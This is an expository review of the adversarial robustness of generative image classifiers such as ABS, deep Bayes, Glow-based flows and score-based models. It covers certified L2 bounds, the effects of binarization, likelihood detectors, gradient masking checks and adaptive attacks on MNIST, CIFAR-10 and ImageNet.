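No general theorem can show that an accurate density model is robust, but robustness can still be proved for one model on one image, and Schott and colleagues did this for ABS. For the digits in the MNIST test set, they computed an L2 distance within which no change can alter the label. This distance averaged 0.69, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, and their attacks typically needed changes about three times as large. Part of this robustness comes from the digits themselves, since giving each image the label of the most similar training image, compared pixel by pixel, was also more robust to L2 changes than the best adversarially trained network of the time.

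### How ABS classifies a digit

Each autoencoder in ABS describes an image with a code $z$ of only eight numbers, and the decoder $G_c$ turns a code into a picture of digit $c$. The Gaussian scale $s$ is fixed and the KL term reduces to $\|z\|^2/2$ plus a constant, so the score of class $c$ is

$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{\|x-G_c(z)\|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2}\right]+\text{const}$$

In effect, ABS redraws the image as each digit from 0 to 9 and picks the digit whose drawing is closest to the original, with a small penalty for unusual drawings.

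ABS classifies an image by trying 8,000 random codes for each digit and improving the best one with 50 gradient steps, which avoids relying on an encoder that an attacker could fool. The codes have eight dimensions, so 8,000 of them amount to about three points per dimension. Covering 64 dimensions as densely would take about $10^{31}$ points, so this kind of search depends on the images being simple.

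Schott and colleagues set the offset $\eta$ so that the median confidence on clean test digits is 90%. With ten classes, the top exponentiated score is then typically about 80 times $\eta$. If that score fell to $\eta$, the confidence would drop to 18%. They tested this by starting from random noise and trying to push each model's confidence in a chosen digit above 90%. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both became confident about unrecognizable images, but ABS did not. The offset does not affect the accuracy figures below.

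### Where the guarantee comes from

Let $r$ be the distance from an image to its reconstruction under the correct digit $y$, and let $z_y$ be the code of that reconstruction. Let $d_c$ be the distance from the image to the closest image that the decoder for a wrong digit $c$ can produce. Suppose an attacker makes a change of L2 length $\epsilon$ to the original image.

The old code for the correct digit is still available, and the altered image is at most $r+\epsilon$ from its picture. Leaving out the constant, the correct digit's score is therefore at least

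$$-\frac{(r+\epsilon)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\|z_y\|^2}{2}$$

Every picture of the wrong digit was at least $d_c$ away and is now at least $d_c-\epsilon$ away, so the wrong digit's score is at most $-(d_c-\epsilon)^2/2s^2$. The label can't change to $c$ while the first number is larger than the second. The $\epsilon^2$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\epsilon<\frac{d_c-r}{2}-\frac{s^2\|z_y\|^2}{2(d_c+r)}$$

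The guaranteed distance is the smallest of these values over the nine wrong digits. The paper prints a slightly different formula, but this one follows from the two bounds. Since the squared error dominates the scores of clean images, the second term should usually be small, which makes the guarantee about half the difference between the two distances. If the correct drawing is 3 away from the image and the best wrong one is 5 away, no change smaller than about 1 can alter the label.

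The guarantee is in L2 because the Gaussian likelihood depends on the image only through its Euclidean distance from the reconstruction. The $\epsilon^2$ terms cancel only because all classes share one fixed scale. If the decoders also output the scale, a very narrow Gaussian close to the altered image could give a wrong digit a far higher likelihood.

The mean guarantee of 0.69 is higher than the 0.48 for an earlier method that reached the same 99% accuracy. For L-infinity changes, a similar calculation guarantees a median of only 0.06. However, if the search misses the closest drawing of a wrong digit, the computed $d_c$ is too large and so is the guarantee. Schott and colleagues argue that this rarely matters with eight-dimensional codes and thousands of starting points, but it makes the guarantee a careful estimate rather than a formal certificate.

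### What the attacks found

ABS has no direct gradient for an attack to follow, because its score comes from a search. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give it an unfair advantage. To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically, transferred attacks from other networks, ran the boundary attack, and designed a latent descent attack specifically for ABS. The latent descent attack moves the image 1% of the way towards the best drawing of a wrong digit and repeats until the label changes, then shrinks the change as far as possible.

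They kept the most successful attack for each image, which matters because no single attack was best everywhere. At a budget of 1.5, ABS kept at least 83% accuracy against each L2 attack alone, but 80% against the combination. The table shows accuracy under the combined attacks.

| Model | Clean | L2 of 1.5 | L-infinity of 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
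| Ordinary network, binarized inputs | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, binarized inputs | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS was the most robust to L2 changes. Fooling it took a median change of 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network and 1.1 for the ordinary one. As one would hope, most of the altered digits also looked ambiguous to people, somewhere between the original digit and the wrong one. The adversarially trained network did well only against L-infinity changes, the kind it was trained on.

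But ABS almost completely fails at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. This isn't really surprising, since moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces an L2 change of 8.4, more than five times the L2 budget in the table. A Gaussian pixel log-likelihood sums the squared errors of all the pixels, so these small shifts add up.

### Rounding pixels to black and white

The binarized version of ABS uses the same autoencoders with the same weights, but sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white before classifying. This raises accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 from 8% to 77%.

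With the predictions fixed, binarization turns each pixel's contribution to the log-ratio from a sloping line into a step that is flat on both sides of 0.5 and jumps by $\Delta/s^2$ at the threshold. An attacker who raises a black pixel to 0.3 or lowers a white pixel to 0.7 doesn't change its binarized value. Changes this size can only move pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold, and MNIST has few of these because its pixels are almost all close to black or white.

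Binary ABS also has the class multipliers described earlier, which come from discriminative fine-tuning and could account for some of the difference between the two versions. But binarization had much the same effect on an ordinary network without any generative model, raising it from 0% to 64%, though that network was also trained on binarized images. Most of the L-infinity robustness therefore seems to come from discarding small differences in brightness, which works on digits because those differences carry hardly any information.

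Binarization lowered accuracy under L2 attacks from 80% to 39%, probably because a step magnifies small changes at the threshold. Raising a grey pixel from 0.45 to 0.5 adds very little to the L2 size of the perturbation, but it changes the classifier's input from black to white. An attacker can therefore redraw the grey edges of the strokes with a small perturbation. A fully black pixel must change by 0.5 to become white, so an attack with an L2 limit of 1.5 can flip only nine of those.

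The robustness of the two ABS versions depends heavily on how they treat pixel values. A smooth squared error protects well against L2 changes but very little against L-infinity changes of 0.3, and a hard threshold does roughly the opposite, so neither version is robust to both.

### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues built a classifier called deep Bayes at about the same time. It also combines variational autoencoders with a squared-error pixel likelihood, but it uses an encoder instead of the search, which makes it much faster.

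The classifiers compared differ in how they connect the image $x$, the label $y$ and the code $z$. In some, the decoder receives the label directly. In others, called bottleneck models, it receives only the code, so all information about the class must pass through $z$. The models also differ in whether the label depends on the code or the code depends on the label. ABS corresponds to the structure called GFY.

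The table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) and a variant with momentum, which smooths each step by averaging it with earlier ones. Both attacks have full access to the model. The L-infinity budget is 0.3 for digits and 0.05 for a second task with photographs. The last row is a discriminative model with a bottleneck.

| Model | Structure | Digits, PGD | Digits, momentum | Photographs, PGD | Photographs, momentum |
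|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ | 7.7% | 9.0% | 67.7% | 58.1% |
| GFY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ | 5.6% | 6.8% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
| GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z)$ | 32.5% | 5.6% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| GBY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z)$ | 9.0% | 1.5% | 67.3% | 56.5% |
| DBX | $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z)$ | 6.0% | 19.7% | 4.2% | 6.1% |

On digits, these numbers are low. GFY's 5.6% is close to ABS's 8% at the same budget. GBZ looks much better under PGD, but adding momentum reduces its accuracy from 32.5% to 5.6%, so PGD must have been getting stuck. The discriminative model did better than all four generative ones under the momentum attack.

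The evidence for deep Bayes classifiers is stronger at smaller perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.1, the generative models had 80% to 87% accuracy on digits under PGD, compared with 48% to 83% for the discriminative models. Many of the successful Carlini–Wagner attacks on digits produced ambiguous images, such as a 4 that looked like a 9.

Deep Bayes also has three detectors. Two are the likelihood rules described earlier, which check $\log p(x)$ and $\log p(x,y)$ for the predicted label. The third rejects an image if the classifier's output probabilities differ too much from the average output for training images of the predicted class. Unlike the likelihood rules, it would work with any classifier. Each detector wrongly rejects 5% of clean training images. On digits at a budget of 0.3, the $\log p(x)$ rule caught 84% to 98% of successful PGD attacks that were not designed to evade it.

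### Airplanes and frogs

For photographs, Li and colleagues used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, because two of their generative models were less than 50% accurate on the full ten-class task. On these two classes, the generative models labelled 89% to 92% of clean images correctly, compared with 95% to 97% for the discriminative models. Li and colleagues then attacked the 1,577 test images that every model labelled correctly.

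The generative models were far more robust than the discriminative ones here, even though the perturbation budget of 0.05 is larger than the usual 8/255. This may be partly because the task is easy. Airplanes tend to appear against pale sky and frogs against brown or green ground, so average colour alone is a strong clue to the class, and a small perturbation barely changes that average.

Detection was much worse on photographs than on digits. At a budget of 0.1, the rule based on $\log p(x)$ detected 34% to 58% of successful PGD attacks on digits but only 8% to 14% on photographs, hardly more than the 5% of clean images it rejects. The stricter rule detected about 6% of successful attacks on GBZ and 1% on GBY when the attacker also targeted that rule.

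Li and colleagues themselves blame the pixel likelihood. They suspect the attacker found a "hole", a region close to real images where the model wrongly assigns high density. They suggest that squared error on pixels isn't well suited to natural images, and they got better results by applying squared error to the features of a trained network instead.

### Did gradient masking inflate the results?

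Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by attacking the models without using their gradients. On 1,000 digits at a budget of 0.3, PGD left the models with between 2.3% and 29.7% accuracy, while SPSA, which estimates gradients from the scores, left them with between 56% and 79%. Attacks transferred from substitute networks also did worse than PGD, so the researchers concluded that masking was unlikely.

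This check can show that gradients are worse than the alternatives, but not that they are good. The random codes in deep Bayes add noise to both PGD's gradients and SPSA's estimates. GBZ's results also showed a warning sign from Athalye and colleagues' list. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, yet GBZ still labelled 11.6% of attacked digits correctly under PGD.

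In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined GBZ with the original code and models. They first tried random perturbations, and accuracy on digits fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts per image. The perturbations contributed little to this drop. The model mislabels a clean digit 5% to 10% of the time because of the codes it randomly draws, so an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until the model makes an error. Drawing more codes would fix this but make the classifier slower.

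GBZ's score is the sum of four terms: the squared error of the reconstruction, the error in predicting the label from the code, and two terms for how probable the code is. Only the label term separated the classes, because the other three were nearly the same for every class. A PGD attack that targeted the label term and averaged over 100 codes instead of ten reduced accuracy on digits to below 5%.

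This changes what we can conclude about pixel likelihoods from GBZ's results. GBZ's decoder doesn't take the label as input, so the class can affect the reconstruction only through the code, and evidently that effect was very small. The label came almost entirely from $p(y\mid z)$, a network that predicts the class from the code much as a discriminative classifier would. So GBZ, the most robust deep Bayes model, in practice barely used its model of pixels to classify. This may not hold for the other structures, particularly GFY, which has no such label predictor.

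The detectors were also weaker than they looked. Li and colleagues had tested them on digits against an attacker who knew about them and had a budget of 0.2. As the attacker put more weight on fooling the detector, the detector caught fewer attacks, but the classifier also made fewer mistakes. They concluded that the attack could not break both together. However, at the best setting for the attacker, GBZ mislabelled 28.8% of the digits and the detector missed 77.6% of those, so about 22% of all digits got through with a wrong label.

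Tramèr and colleagues did better against the detector that compares output probabilities. The detector caught only 20% of the digits altered by their attack on the label term, even though that attack didn't try to evade it. An improved version produced digits that each fooled both the classifier and the detector 90% of the time. The attack always succeeded once they fixed the random draws, a change that did not affect accuracy on unaltered digits.

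### Does ABS survive a stronger attack?

ABS has held up better, at least under L2. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, found a way to get gradients through ABS's search. Differentiating through hundreds of search steps takes a lot of computation, and the gradient tends to vanish. Their attack lets the search finish, then takes five steps uphill from the best code and descends again. It differentiates only through those last few steps, which is enough to estimate how the best code shifts when the image changes.

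They tested it on 100 images in a two-class task, telling 3s from 5s, and compared it with a version of the latent descent attack. Their brightness scale runs from −1 to 1, so the distances here are halved to match those above. With eight-number codes, the average L2 change needed to fool ABS fell from 3.1 to 2.4. With 32-number codes, it fell from 2.7 to just under 2.

The new attack is clearly better than latent descent, but it did not destroy the robustness of ABS. Its result of 2.4 is about the same as the median of 2.3 that Schott and colleagues had found by combining many attacks. The comparison is rough, because a two-class task gives the attacker only one wrong label to aim for, so it should require larger changes. Chen and colleagues describe ABS as still comparable in robustness to adversarial training.

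They also found that longer codes made ABS less robust. With codes of 32 numbers, the autoencoder for 3s could draw a passable 5, and vice versa. The guarantee derived above explains why this reduces robustness. A more flexible decoder can get closer to images of the wrong digit, which reduces $d_c$, and if $d_c$ shrinks by more than $r$ does, the guaranteed distance shrinks too. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing codes that are rare in the training data, but robustness did not noticeably improve.

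Tramèr and colleagues left it as an open exercise whether their attacks on deep Bayes would also work on ABS.

### Why digits are an easy case

The nearest-neighbour classifier's results are the strongest evidence that MNIST itself helps. This classifier only stores the training images and gives each new digit the label of the closest one, yet its accuracy is 96.9% on clean digits and 53% under L2 perturbations of up to 1.5. ABS works similarly, but it compares the image with every picture its decoders can generate instead of a finite set of stored images.

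These classifiers did well on handwritten digits because the Euclidean distance between two digits roughly matches how different they look. Suppose that turning a 1 into a 7 takes a bar of 16 white pixels. That change has an L2 length of 4. Halfway there, at a length of 2, the bar is grey and the digit is ambiguous. The median change needed to fool ABS is close to this halfway length. Distance doesn't match appearance in this way for photographs. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 is a change of length 5.5, yet the image still shows the same object.

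Black backgrounds also help, at least when the scale is fixed. All ten decoders predict black in the corners of the image, so $\Delta$ is close to zero there and those pixels contribute almost nothing to the log-ratio. Small differences between the decoders' predictions stay small in the log-ratio, because neither ABS nor deep Bayes has a learned scale that could shrink and amplify them.

Extending the approach beyond digits has proved difficult. In a preliminary experiment, ABS labelled only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and it needs a separate autoencoder and a separate search for every class. Ju and Wagner extended it to more complex images in 2020, in a model called E-ABS. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, identifies "out-of-domain reconstructions" as one obstacle, in which an overly powerful generator can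 produce images unlike any in its training data. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in ABS with longer codes. The thesis's method for reducing this weakness, together with other changes, extended robust classification from simple digits to structured colour images. Measuring the similarity between an image and its reconstruction was a further obstacle on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where a new similarity measure improved the results considerably.

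## What happens on natural images?

Photographs lack most of the properties that made digits easy, and generative classifiers have done badly on them. Fetaya and colleagues combined flow-based classifiers with a likelihood detector, and one attack fooled the classifiers and evaded the detector on every CIFAR-10 photograph. Later models label photographs far more accurately, but attackers can still fool them with changes too small to see.

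### Training a flow to classify photographs

Fetaya and colleagues used a version of Glow with one Gaussian per class over $z$. Trained on likelihood alone, it labelled 96.9% of digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The low accuracy on photographs isn't surprising, since labelling an image perfectly can improve its log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats.

They raised the accuracy in two ways. One was to add a classification loss and shrink the likelihood term:

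$$-\frac{\log p(x\mid y)}{D}-\log p(y\mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, so on CIFAR-10 one nat of classification loss counts as much as 3,072 nats of image likelihood. The other was a "split" model, which reserves a small part of $z$ for the label and trains that part like the outputs of a discriminative network. The rest of $z$ describes the image.

| Model | Digits, accuracy | Digits, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension |
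|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Added classification loss | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10 the extra accuracy costs 0.06 to 0.07 bits per dimension, or roughly 130 to 150 nats per image. (These scores aren't exactly comparable with published ones, because the researchers padded the images with channels of random noise.)

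The trade-off was steeper for PixelCNN++. Fetaya and colleagues replaced its ten-component mixture with a single logistic per class, which also removes the wide extra components that can reduce the penalty for a large error. With likelihood training alone, the model scored 3.05 bits per dimension and labelled 25.5% of photographs correctly. When they used the same combined loss but multiplied the classification term by another 1,000, accuracy rose to 85.8% and the score worsened to 3.34, a drop in log-likelihood of about 620 nats per image. They did not report attacks on this model.

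They also suspected that the Gaussian over $z$ was part of the problem, since its heavy penalty for confident mistakes might push the classes together. But replacing it with a Laplace or Cauchy distribution made no significant difference.

Weighting the label this heavily makes these models partly discriminative, so their failures under attack are weaker evidence about classifiers that learn from likelihood alone.

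### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

The attacks had an L2 budget of 1.5 on digits and only 33/255 on photographs, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.6 of a brightness level. The detector accepted every clean test digit, but on CIFAR-10 its threshold of 4 bits per dimension rejected 21.4% of clean test photographs.

Fetaya and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and the boundary attack, first against the classifier alone and then against the classifier and detector together. To adapt the boundary attack, they treated rejection as an eleventh class, "non-image". The attack normally starts from random noise, which the detector rejects, so they started it from a real image of the target class.

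The table gives results for the model with the added classification loss. "Fooled" is the share of attacks that produced a wrong label, and "undetected" is the share that also passed the detector.

| Attack | Digits, fooled | Digits, undetected | CIFAR-10, fooled | CIFAR-10, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, classifier only | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, both | 100% | 17% | 99% | 6% |
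| Boundary, classifier only | 82% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Boundary, both | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adapted boundary attack succeeded every time against both this model and the split one. The adapted Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows gradients, got past the detector only 6% of the time. Such a large advantage for an attack that doesn't use gradients is a warning sign of gradient masking. Testing with only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have made the detector seem to work. Fetaya and colleagues note that Li and colleagues did not try the boundary attack on their airplane and frog images.

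The adapted attack's 0% on digits is not good evidence of robustness. The simpler boundary attack, which did not account for the detector, still evaded it on 43% of digits within the same budget, so undetected adversarial examples exist for at least that share of the images and the adapted attack failed to find them. Without the detector, the classifier isn't robust on digits, since the Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded against it. ABS kept 80% accuracy at the same budget without any detector. The flow does better on digits than on photographs only at detection, and only against some attacks.

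### Blending two images

The adapted boundary attack starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original, so its route runs roughly along the line between the two. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the detector blocks this route for digits but not for photographs. They tested this by blending pairs of real images from different classes:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_0,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

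Halfway along, the result is a double exposure, such as a faint ship over a faint horse. A good density model should assign it a low likelihood.

For 1,487 pairs of digits, the average likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either original, and the probabilities of both classes dropped sharply. Across 100 values of $\alpha$ per pair, the detector accepted every blend in only 0.5% of pairs. It accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, these blends were slightly more probable than the real photographs, and the predicted class changed smoothly from one photograph's class to the other's.

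Contrast probably explains much of this. If two unrelated photographs vary equally around the same average brightness, an even blend of them has half the variance of either one. Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows give higher likelihoods to images with lower variance. A blend of two digits also has less contrast, but it contains grey strokes, which are rare in a dataset where nearly every pixel is black or white.

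### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 classes are harder to tell apart than MNIST classes, and the images are also harder to model. Fetaya and colleagues separated these two differences by placing MNIST digits on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The pixels that identify the digit are the same as before, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from the background. The researchers also made versions with blurred backgrounds, which contain less detail to model.

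| Background | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% | 1.10 |
| Photograph, strong blur | 99% | 1.67 |
| Photograph, light blur | 99% | 3.30 |
| Photograph, no blur | 98% | 4.58 |

Accuracy barely changed, but the images became much harder to model. As with CIFAR-10 photographs, the likelihood of blends of two digits on unblurred backgrounds did not drop midway between the two images. So blends can have high likelihood even when the classes are easy to distinguish.

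Fetaya and colleagues did not report attacks on these images, so their experiment shows what makes blends likely but not whether likely blends make a classifier fragile. A later model helped to answer that question.

### Accurate, with a good likelihood, and still fragile

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, built a classifier that largely escaped the trade-off between accuracy and likelihood. Their model belongs to the diffusion family, but instead of comparing noise-prediction errors it computes the likelihood with a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula. A learned function $\tilde f_\theta$ gradually moves the image $x(0)$ to a point $x(T)$ that should look like Gaussian noise, and

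$$\log p(x(0)\mid y)=\log p_T(x(T))+\int_0^T\nabla\cdot\tilde f_\theta(x(t),t,y)\,dt$$

The integral replaces the determinants in an ordinary flow, adding up how much the space around the image stretches or shrinks along the way. A single network handles all ten classes, with the label as an input. Training a separate network for each class was unstable and led to overfitting, because each network had only a tenth of the data.

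The classifier labelled 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, close to the 95.42% of a comparable discriminative network, and scored 3.11 bits per dimension. Its training maximized likelihood and used no classification loss. A model trained this way can therefore learn the labels even though getting them right raises the likelihood only slightly.

*Flowing Backwards* (2025) describes a way to classify with class-conditional flows that uses less compute and needs no extra training. The method gives the flow an equal mixture of all the class labels, calculates how the image's likelihood would respond to more weight on each class, and picks the class with the largest response. This takes one gradient computation instead of a separate likelihood computation for every class.

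Despite its accuracy, the model was not robust. Zimmermann and colleagues attacked 216 images with projected gradient descent, and the model misclassified all of them, both at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and at an L2 budget of 0.5. The sample is small because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on the graphics processor they used. Even so, if the true robust accuracy were above 1.4%, there would be at least a 95% chance that one or more images in a random sample of 216 survived the attack. Gradient masking does not weaken this conclusion, because it can only make attacks fail.

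(The paper compares these zeros with a robust discriminative network, for which it prints 82.32% under L-infinity attacks and 66.56% under L2 attacks. The two figures appear to be swapped. Salvatore and colleagues list 71.07% at the same L-infinity budget for one of the most robust networks of 2023, so 82.32% is not credible for a network from 2021.)

Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the blending test on 500 pairs of photographs. This time the model correctly assigned lower likelihood to images near the middle of the blend than to the original photographs, but it was still completely vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

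High likelihoods for blends therefore can't be a necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They may still have helped the boundary attack against the flows of Fetaya and colleagues, since that attack had to move between two real images without triggering a detector. Projected gradient descent, however, stays within 8/255 of the original image, and the likelihood of a distant halfway point is weak evidence of what happens that close to a real image.

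The classifier had no clear advantage under ordinary image damage either. On a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was 76.2% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network. But that set includes noise corruptions, which suit a model that learns by removing noise. Without them, the classifier was 75.7% accurate and the discriminative network 80.2%.

### More weight on the image

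*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) measured how robustness changes as a model becomes more generative. It trained flows on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The flows had a design close to that of ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network. Their loss was $\mathcal L_X+\beta\mathcal L_Y$, where $\mathcal L_X$ measures how well the model describes the image and $\mathcal L_Y$ how well it predicts the label, so a smaller $\beta$ puts more weight on the image.

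They attacked 200 test images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, aiming for a random wrong label for each. The detector rejected images whose likelihood was unusually low or unusually high. To evade it, the attacker pulled the image's log-likelihood towards the median for the training images. The table gives the average perturbation size as a multiple of that needed against ResNet-50, both for attacks that ignore the detector and for attacks that put heavy weight on evading it. The AUROC measures how well attacked images can be told from clean ones.

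| $\beta$ | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Size, ignoring detector | Size, evading detector | AUROC, ignoring detector | AUROC, evading detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| No $\mathcal L_X$ | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
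| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | 1.0 | – | – | – |

More weight on the image does help. At $\beta=1$, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large as against ResNet-50, or about four times as large when also evading the detector. But nearly every attack succeeded against every classifier, and the perturbations remained hard to see. The price is ten percentage points of accuracy. (Zimmermann and colleagues list the result for $\beta=1$ in their comparison of CIFAR-10 models, although it is for ImageNet.)

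Some of these models are barely generative. The flows with $\beta=4$ or more score worse than 8 bits per dimension, which is what a model would get by treating all pixel values as equally likely. Only the first two rows are useful evidence about generative classifiers, and even there the detector at $\beta=2$ does worse than chance against an attacker who targets it.

When the attack succeeded, the two most generative models ($\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$) were the most confident in the wrong label. Their confidence averaged almost exactly 100%, even though the attack required only a slight lead for the wrong class. ResNet-50 averaged 67% under the same attack. Mackowiak and colleagues traced this to the attack's second stage, in which the attacker shrinks the perturbation after the label has changed. Shrinking it happens to increase the wrong class's lead.

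Detection was nearly perfect against an attacker who required the highest possible confidence. But that attacker needed plainly visible perturbations and had no reason to want so much confidence.

The images that evaded the detector had uniformly lower contrast. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that the attack lowers contrast to make up for the likelihood it loses when it adds noise. This is direct evidence that attackers can exploit the high likelihood of flat images, although here they did so to fool the detector and not to change the label.

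### Attacking the likelihood itself

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked $p(x)$ alone, without using labels. They used projected gradient descent to make ordinary photographs as improbable as possible under Glow. They then tried to protect the model with adversarial training and with a hybrid version that trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The table gives the average bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for each L-infinity budget, measured in brightness levels.

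| Training | No attack | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

With ordinary training, changing each value by at most one level lowers the log-likelihood by 2.9 bits per dimension, or about 6,200 nats per image. Most of this drop might be the same for all classes and cancel from the class log-ratio. But if 0.1% of it did not cancel, the log-ratio would move by about 6 nats, enough to overturn a label assigned with 99% confidence.

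A narrow Gaussian can explain only part of the table. With fixed predictions, its penalty grows at most with the square of the perturbation, so doubling the perturbation should raise the penalty at most fourfold. From one level to two, the increase over the clean score goes from 2.9 to 10.6 bits, which is close to that limit. From four levels to eight, it grows more than 6,000-fold. The perturbation must also be changing the network's internal scaling, with the effects multiplying from layer to layer. A few extreme images may also dominate the average. On photographs of bedrooms, the same kind of model's score rose only from 2.4 to 27.0 at eight levels, roughly in proportion to the budget.

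RealNVP, an earlier flow, was also vulnerable. On photographs of faces, a 50-step attack limited to changes of eight levels raised the score from 2.9 to 24.9 bits per dimension, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 5.8. The attack also worked in reverse. Changing an image of pure noise by up to eight levels gave it a likelihood similar to that of an ordinary photograph, though it still looked like noise.

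Hybrid training makes the likelihood much more stable under attack. It raises the score on clean images by 0.2 bits per dimension (lower is better), but reduces the score under the strongest attack from two million to 5.9. Pope and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simple model in which the data follow a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. The most damaging perturbation pushes each point directly away from the mean. Training on the perturbed points leaves the learned mean unchanged but increases the learned variance.

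If training multiplies the variance by $k$, the damage from an attack falls by the same factor, while the average log-likelihood of clean data in $n$ dimensions drops by

$$\frac n2\left(\log k+\frac1k-1\right)$$

Doubling the variance therefore halves the sensitivity and lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.14 bits per dimension. In effect, adversarial training accepts this loss in return for a larger scale, which ordinary likelihood training does not reward.

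In this simple case, however, a larger scale wouldn't make labels harder to change, because a scale that all classes share doesn't affect the boundary between them. It could even weaken a likelihood detector, because an attacked image would lose less likelihood and look more normal. Hybrid training might do more in a deep flow, where it can also change how the network responds to small perturbations. Testing this would require training class-conditional flows this way and attacking their labels.

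When the variance differs between directions, the theory also identifies the most vulnerable one. For an image at the mean, a perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$ lowers the log-likelihood most along the direction in which the data vary least. The drop is $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in that direction. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the directions of least variance are fine patterns in which neighbouring pixels alternate between higher and lower values. This is the same problem as in smooth regions, but it arises here without an explicit scale for each pixel.

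### Weighing the proposed causes

Fetaya and colleagues blame entropy unrelated to the class, such as the pose of a cat. Digits have much less of it, because knowing that an image shows a 7 determines most of its pixels. The experiment with photographic backgrounds is good evidence that this entropy gives blends high likelihoods, and so makes detection harder. The evidence that it causes wrong labels is weaker. The score-based classifier was trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same unrelated variation, and it learned the labels and gave low likelihoods to blends, but still failed under attack. Attacking the digits at each level of background blur would be a much better test, because the blur changes the unrelated variation while the digits stay the same.

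Fetaya and colleagues add that the number of dimensions doesn't cause the vulnerability. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recently found that ordinary networks were easier to attack on the same photographs at higher resolution, even though the classes were more concentrated. They point out that concentration alone can't guarantee a robust classifier, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Their result doesn't refute the entropy explanation, because shrinking a photograph removes fine detail as well as pixels, and much of that detail is unrelated to the class.

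Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that pixel distance explains the difference, because it roughly matches appearance for digits but not for photographs. This is convincing for ABS, whose guarantee shrinks when a wrong reconstruction is nearly as close to the image as the correct one. That is likely if two photographs of dogs are no closer in pixel distance than photographs of a dog and a cat. The explanation applies less directly to flows and score-based models, because their likelihoods don't depend on the distance to a reconstruction. It explains why nobody has a similar guarantee for those models, but not why changes of a few brightness levels are so damaging.

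The third suggestion, which Zimmermann and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, is that a robust generative classifier needs a small latent space. A decoder with an eight-number code can produce only an eight-dimensional surface of images, and most images of other classes are far from it. Flows and score-based models have as many latent dimensions as the image has pixel values, so each class model can represent any image. Chen and colleagues tested this suggestion only within ABS, on 3s and 5s. The flows of Fetaya and colleagues offer some indirect support. On the same kind of digits and with the same L2 budget, they had no robustness without a detector, while ABS had considerable robustness. But ABS also has a fixed scale and searches for its codes, and either could account for the difference.

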